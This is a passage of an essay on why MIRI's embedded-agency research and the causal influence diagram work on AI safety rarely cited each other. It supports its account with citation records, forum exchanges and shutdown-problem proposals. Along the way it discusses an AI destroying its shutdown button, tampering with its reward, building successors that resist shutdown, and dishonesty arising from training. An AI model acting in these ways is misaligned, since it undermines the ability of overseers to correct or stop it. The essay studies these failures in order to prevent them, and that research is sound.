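Both papers cite "Embedded Agency". Lewandowski and colleagues also cite Orseau and Ring's 2012 model, but no work on causal influence diagrams. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a 2015 paper on decision theory that Everitt co-wrote, which predates the diagrams.

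### Asking a system what it knows

The world-model theorems suggest a way to infer what a capable system knows from its behavior. Asking the system would be simpler, provided it answers honestly. The impossibility result by Friedl and colleagues, published in June 2026, concerns whether training can guarantee honest answers.

As in the 2024 theorem, they define an agent by the policy it adopts after each possible change to its environment, and call it *robustly capable* if that policy is always optimal. A *training strategy* consists of an objective, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. If the strategy doesn't favour any particular agent among those that are robustly capable in training, it may return one that imitates a fallible evaluator. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, because the imitator also earns full reward.

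This shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. But a learning algorithm might favour honest agents for another reason, such as their simplicity, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Friedl and colleagues also use the 2024 theorem to prove their more encouraging result, that an agent's honest answers are always true if it is capable enough and has enough information. They describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. The referee will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong, and only better information would help. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules them because he thinks they have taken bribes. He is honest too, but has a false model of the world. By the 2024 theorem,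 a referee who adapted well enough to every change would have a nearly correct model and would trust the linesmen.

This part of the argument still assumes that the task is unmediated, so it doesn't cover a forecast of bankruptcy that helps cause the bankruptcy. The same restriction applies to the result that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on this assumption.

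Economists already know how to get honest answers in some situations. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the item each time, whereas Friedl and colleagues want a system that stays honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

They assume that the system and its developers share the same variables. The procedures for extracting world models have a similar requirement, because the person running them must already have a list of variables or states. An agent smaller than its world has to leave out or merge many details, and none of these theorems gives it a reason to merge them as people do.

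## Why the two lines of work rarely met

Papers on causal influence diagrams often cited MIRI's work, usually in passing, but MIRI's main survey of embedded agency never mentioned the diagrams.

### Who cites whom

Demski and Garrabrant revised "Embedded Agency" in October 2020, twenty months after the first paper on causal influence diagrams came out. Its 63 references include one paper by Everitt, the 2017 study of corrupted rewards, cited for its idea of decoupled feedback. "Embedded Agency" cites nothing on influence diagrams and nothing by Pearl, although one of its four versions of Goodhart's law is about mistaking correlation for causation. Timing doesn't explain these omissions, because the paper also cites *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which came out four months after the first diagram paper.

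Citations in the other direction are more common.

| Work | What it uses from MIRI researchers |
|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | "Embedded Agency", and Botworld as a model for their simulator |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | two sentences on "Embedded Agency", and the 2015 corrigibility paper |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2022 | a 2016 forum post by Jessica Taylor, as a special case of their method |
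| Kenton and colleagues, 2022 | Garrabrant, in a list of earlier informal descriptions of agents |
| MacDermott and colleagues, 2023 | functional decision theory, as one of three main theories |
| Jørgensen and colleagues, 2026 | factored space models, as a possible future replacement for Pearl's framework |

The reward tampering paper discusses embedded agency in only two sentences. It explains the term in the first, and in the second it notes that people often count the reward process as part of the agent, which makes reward tampering one of the issues that embedded agency raises. MacDermott and colleagues, by contrast, needed MIRI's theory for their whole classification.

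REALab is the strongest evidence that the two sides did not ignore each other. Its name is a recursive acronym for "REALab Embedded Agency Lab", and Kumar and colleagues say Demski and Garrabrant share their view that tampering arises because an agent learns from feedback it can influence.

### Shared authors and forum exchanges

The two groups also had people in common. Armstrong co-wrote the corrigibility paper with three MIRI researchers, and Everitt and colleagues thank him for his help with the reward tampering paper. That paper's co-authors include Hutter, whose AIXI was MIRI's standard example of a dualistic agent, and Kumar, who had written a paper with Fallenstein in 2015 about getting a proof checker to reason about its own logic. Ryan Carey had worked on corrigibility at MIRI before he co-wrote the main papers on incentives.

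The reference lists show more people who worked in both areas. In 2016, Jan Leike wrote a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein on agents that reason about one another, and he later worked with Everitt on test environments for AI safety. Chris van Merwijk and Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Garrabrant. Mikulik then wrote with Everitt about systems that exploit badly specified goals, and van Merwijk wrote with Carey and Everitt about the value of information.

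Given this much overlap, the two sides very likely knew about each other. Everitt also discussed MIRI's topics on the forums where its researchers posted. In one exchange, Everitt and someone who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* discussed optimisers that arise inside a trained system. The co-writer thought the diagrams might make their own analysis more precise. Everitt wondered whether one could derive a diagram of the inner optimiser from a diagram of the outer one, but had no concrete ideas for doing so.

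Another exchange was about logical causes. Suppose two variables both report the same binary digit of pi, one that nobody has looked up. You would give each variable even odds of being 0 or 1, yet they always agree, and neither causes the other. Everitt replied that the variables aren't correlated in the statistical sense, because they are random only to someone who hasn't done the calculation. Their agreement might have a common logical "cause", but Everitt didn't think anyone yet knew how to formalise that. In another comment, Everitt suggested that logical induction, a method Garrabrant and others developed for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might help with a problem of formalisation. Everitt added that others would know much more about it.

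Everitt also argued that agent foundations, MIRI's field, might turn from artificial agency towards human agency. For example, a change in a person's values is a kind of self-modification, which researchers had already studied in artificial agents.

### Different questions

Neither group seems to have published an explanation of why they interacted so little. But both described their aims and assumptions, so one can test possible explanations against those descriptions and the citation record.

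One explanation is that the two groups were asking different questions. A designer wants to know what a given agent would gain by changing something, while Emmy has to work out what it means to choose at all. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent can "freely select" its actions, and they defend the assumption by pointing out that people, animals and robots are essentially free to act towards their objectives. Demski and Garrabrant find choice itself puzzling. Emmy will take only one action, so they don't see what it means for her to choose one that is better than the rest. Assuming free choice lets Everitt and colleagues go on to analyse incentives, but it skips the step that Demski and Garrabrant want explained.

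This explanation works well for the years up to 2021, but less well afterwards. In 2022 the causal researchers began to ask what an agent is, and in 2023 they compared decision theories. In the introduction to a series of forum posts, they said they hoped to build a theory of agency and named agent foundations among the research directions they wanted to complement. By then, outsiders were grouping the two lines of work together. The forum post *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* lists *Discovering Agents* and "Embedded Agency" in a single family of research on the foundations of intelligent systems.

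If the groups had stayed apart because they asked different questions, contact should have increased once their questions became more similar. The causal group did begin to cite Garrabrant's work on agents and MIRI's decision theory. But in 2025 Lewandowski and colleagues, who belonged to neither group, still cited the MIRI side and not the causal side.

### Starting from confusion or from a risk

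Demski and Garrabrant give their own account of how their work differs from more applied research on AI alignment, though they don't mention the causal group. They compare the difference to the one between science and engineering. Applied researchers reason backwards from what a system has to do to what they need, while Demski and Garrabrant reason forwards from whatever confuses them, hoping to collect enough insights to make alignment more manageable. They warn against linking each puzzle directly to a particular way an AI could fail.

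The causal researchers usually connected their work to the risks of advanced AI. In a talk abstract, for example, Everitt (2022) first warns that advanced AI might not share human interests. He then says that researchers must identify the pitfalls and find ways to avoid them, and presents causality as a framework for doing so.

What Kumar and colleagues did with Botworld shows the difference. Botworld's agents are part of the simulated world, but REALab's are ordinary Python programs outside it, because Kumar and colleagues wanted to experiment with deep reinforcement learning. They thought that putting only the feedback inside the world was a good compromise between the computing power available and the tampering problems that mattered most. They offer REALab as a unit test, a basic check that an algorithm should pass before anyone uses it where tampering is possible. Demski and Garrabrant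 were looking for problems that nobody yet knew how to pose, while Kumar and colleagues say in their conclusion that they hope to convince readers that tampering is a well-posed problem.

But this doesn't explain the missing references, because "Embedded Agency" covers several practical designs, including quantilizers, Dewey's observation-utility maximizer and decoupled feedback. A paper that analyses which agents have a reason to tamper with their reward would have fitted alongside them.

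The two groups were also more alike than the comparison with science and engineering suggests. The *Discovering Agents* co-author who thought its experiments were mainly of conceptual value also thought it almost irrelevant whether anyone had a practical algorithm for inferring the diagrams. Demski and Garrabrant say that curiosity isn't the ultimate reason they favour their problems. Both groups wanted safer AI and worked mostly on concepts. They differed more in how soon they expected a concept to be useful.

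### Doubts about interventions

Perhaps researchers in agent foundations ignored the diagrams because they rejected the causal assumptions behind them. Discussions of the shutdown problem offer some evidence for this. The forum post *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* objects to designs in which an agent reasons about an intervention on its shutdown button, and credits Yudkowsky with one of the objections. The post favors a solution without causal counterfactuals, but leaves open whether one exists.

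A later post, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, describes an agent made of two subagents, each of which can veto any of the agent's actions. One plans as if an intervention had fixed the shutdown button as unpressed, and the other as if it had been fixed as pressed. Neither believes it can affect the button, so neither has a reason to manipulate it. A reader pointed out that such an agent would make bad bets, because both subagents model the button's state as independent of whether a person tried to press it.

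To use invented numbers, suppose that a person tries to press the button half the time, and that the button is pressed exactly when they try. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if the person tries and the button isn't pressed, or if it is pressed without their trying. Otherwise the agent loses 50 cents. The first subagent thinks the button will stay unpressed even when the person tries, so it expects to win half the time and gain 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25 on average. The second thinks the button will be pressed even when the person doesn't try, and expects the same gain. Neither vetoes the bet, so the agent accepts it and loses 50 cents every time.

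One of the proposal's authors suggested adding a third subagent that keeps the original, accurate model and cares only about making money from the others' bets. The author didn't know whether this would give the agent a reason to influence the button again.

Other objections concern embeddedness itself. Pearl's account of how we can study a system in isolation relies on what we already know about which situations repeat. In one forum discussion, a reader objected that nobody can fully shield an experiment from outside influence, even in principle, because the rest of the world also causes the actions of whoever does the shielding. The method works for studying a part of the world that doesn't contain you, but Emmy can't always do that. The other person in the discussion found Pearl's answer about 80% satisfying.

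However, people in agent foundations also used interventions and causal graphs. According to a comment on the shutdown proposal, Soares had once posted a version of MIRI's 2015 design that used interventions. In that version, if nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal reward plus the shutdown reward it would have expected if an intervention had pressed the button. If somebody presses it, the two rewards swap roles. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the literature on functional decision theory uses graphs in Pearl's style for logical causes. Garrabrant named Pearl's work as one of the sources of Cartesian frames. Another researcher on embedded agency thought that causal diagrams with a repeating structure were the natural way to represent both the physical world and the process by which an agent maps it.

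Many researchers in agent foundations used Pearl's tools, though they disliked some of the consequences. They didn't reject causality itself, but they doubted that interventions could explain choice from the point of view of the agent choosing. That doubt is a good reason not to build on influence diagrams, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a survey.

### Conferences, forums and private research

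The two groups also wrote for different readers. In "Embedded Agency", 25 of the 63 references are blog or forum posts, by a generous count that includes personal websites. The causal researchers mostly wrote conference papers, and the website of their Causal Incentives Working Group highlights an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. The conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed 13 members of the group, of whom two worked at Google DeepMind, eleven were at universities and none was at MIRI.

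There is direct evidence that academic life influenced what the causal group worked on. In a forum discussion, one member conceded that the group hadn't engaged much with safety over the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's PhDs. The member was replying to Paul Christiano, who had been asked how useful he found several theoretical research programmes, including the causal work and Cartesian frames. Christiano saw value in both but was somewhat more positive about Cartesian frames. He doubted that incentive analysis could serve as a safety check, because most systems people want to use will have some problematic incentives. The member answered that the group didn't hope to remove every incentive, only to learn when it was possible to remove the incentive to control particular things, such as a shutdown button or a person's values.

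Doctoral students need results that reviewers will recognise, and a completeness proof for a graphical criterion is more likely to qualify than an attempt to say what choice means for Emmy. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the group's early output, which was heavy on definitions and proofs about single decisions.

The Causal Incentives Working Group also tried to reach forum readers with *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of posts written for people from a range of backgrounds. The group planned a sixth post, on how agents generalise to new situations, but the index lists only five. Everitt explained that the sixth had become a low priority and that most of its content would come from the paper on robust agents and causal world models, which the group had already finished.

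These habits made contact less likely but didn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues cited a forum post in a conference paper, and Everitt answered questions on the forums for years.

MIRI's publication policy is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because it can't explain what is missing from the work MIRI did publish. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. But Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency" around the same time, and Garrabrant published work on Cartesian frames and finite factored sets in the following years. The policy may have made MIRI's researchers less inclined to comment on other people's work, although there is no direct evidence of that.

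### Changes in staff and priorities

Staff changes probably mattered more for one strand of the work. MIRI had introduced the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish its original agenda from a second agenda on advanced machine learning, published in 2016. Taylor, who invented the quantilizer and causal indifference, was the MIRI researcher whose ideas came closest to the later work on influence diagrams. She left in 2017, before the first diagram paper appeared, so MIRI had lost the person most likely to notice the connection.

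In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, just after the causal group had begun to publish on MIRI's own subjects, decision theory and corrigibility. This change could explain why MIRI said little about those papers, but not why "Embedded Agency" left out the diagrams in 2020.

The causal researchers' priorities changed too. Farquhar moved on to training methods for language models, while Richens and Everitt began studying what capable agents must know. Meanwhile, agent foundations spread beyond MIRI. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a published dialogue, the participants use "agent foundations" to mean more than "old-school MIRI-type" work on logic and decision theory, and ask whether it should become more like a normal research field. Under a definition that broad, *Discovering Agents* would count as agent foundations.

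No single explanation covers the whole period. The best explanation for the early years is that the two lines of work addressed different questions. Changes in staff and priorities help explain MIRI's later silence. The two lines also had different readers throughout.

### A paperclip maker that ignores its button

The separation left related work uncited, and the clearest example is Taylor's 2016 forum post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalized an idea of Chris Olah's. The post's first example is an AI that maximizes its reward while ignoring any effect its actions have on the source code of the program that computes the reward, so it has no reason to rewrite that code. Current-reward-function optimization has the same purpose, but the 2021 reward tampering paper doesn't cite the post.

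The group lost little by missing the basic idea, because Schmidhuber and Dewey had already published versions of it and Everitt and colleagues cite both. But Taylor also asked what an agent should assume about something if it must ignore its actual effect on it, and the causal researchers would later have to answer that question.

Taylor answered that the agent should assume whatever its own behaviour makes likely, but treat this as independent of the action it is considering. In one example, an AI earns a point for each paperclip if nobody presses its shutdown button. If somebody does press it, the AI earns 10 points for having shut down by itself at the start, 5 for having pressed the button and then shut down, and nothing for making paperclips. The last column of the table shows the average score when there is an even chance that somebody presses the button.

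| Action | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, after which people press the button | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

No single action is stable. If the AI always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. But if it always makes 10 paperclips, people always press the button, so it would have done better to shut down. The only stable solution is to do each half the time. People then press the button half the time, both actions are worth 5, and the other two actions are worth less. The AI has no reason to destroy the button, but few designers would want it to behave this way.

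In a ten-step version of the game, people press the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. Some policies that are optimal under Taylor's rule keep making paperclips after that. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this but couldn't find a stable one.

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed choosing a default action in advance. Suppose the default in the first game is to shut down at once. The agent then scores every action as if the button were unpressed, so it makes 10 paperclips and lets people press the button. It doesn't need to randomise, because the assumption about the button no longer depends on what it does. They also classify decoupled approval as a version of their method, with the agent's own policy as the default. Taylor's rule works in much the same way.

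Taylor's idea took six years to appear in the causal literature as a special case of a more general method. It is unclear whether an earlier citation would have led to that method sooner. Taylor had also warned that it would be hard in practice to define exactly which channel the agent should ignore, and the causal researchers later had the same difficulty with delicate state.

### Starting again from 2015

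Work also went unnoticed in the other direction. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* aimed to get past the obstacles that MIRI had found in 2015. In the comments, Everitt wrote that the proposal seemed closely related to Taylor's causal indifference, and that he and Carey had recently formalised some similar ideas in a paper that also reviewed the literature. He agreed with the proposal that the main remaining problems were how to specify the button in the agent's own model of the world, and how to build an agent that wouldn't override the false beliefs its designers had given it.

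Another reader asked whether the authors knew of Holtman's 2019 paper on the same problem. One author, who had never seen it, spent about an hour on it and concluded that the approach basically didn't work, because the agent would build successors that resist shutdown. The reader replied that Holtman's simulation shows the agent choosing not to build unstoppable successors, and that it was "wasteful at best" to start again as if nobody had made progress since 2015.

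The author and the reader disagreed about what a useful contribution looks like. The author thought Holtman's many time steps and recursive definitions made mistakes harder to spot than in MIRI's simpler model, and didn't want to spend a day or two cleaning them up. The reader offered to program any counterexample the author could come up with. The author suggested that the reader rewrite the proof for the simplest possible case, perhaps with only two time steps.
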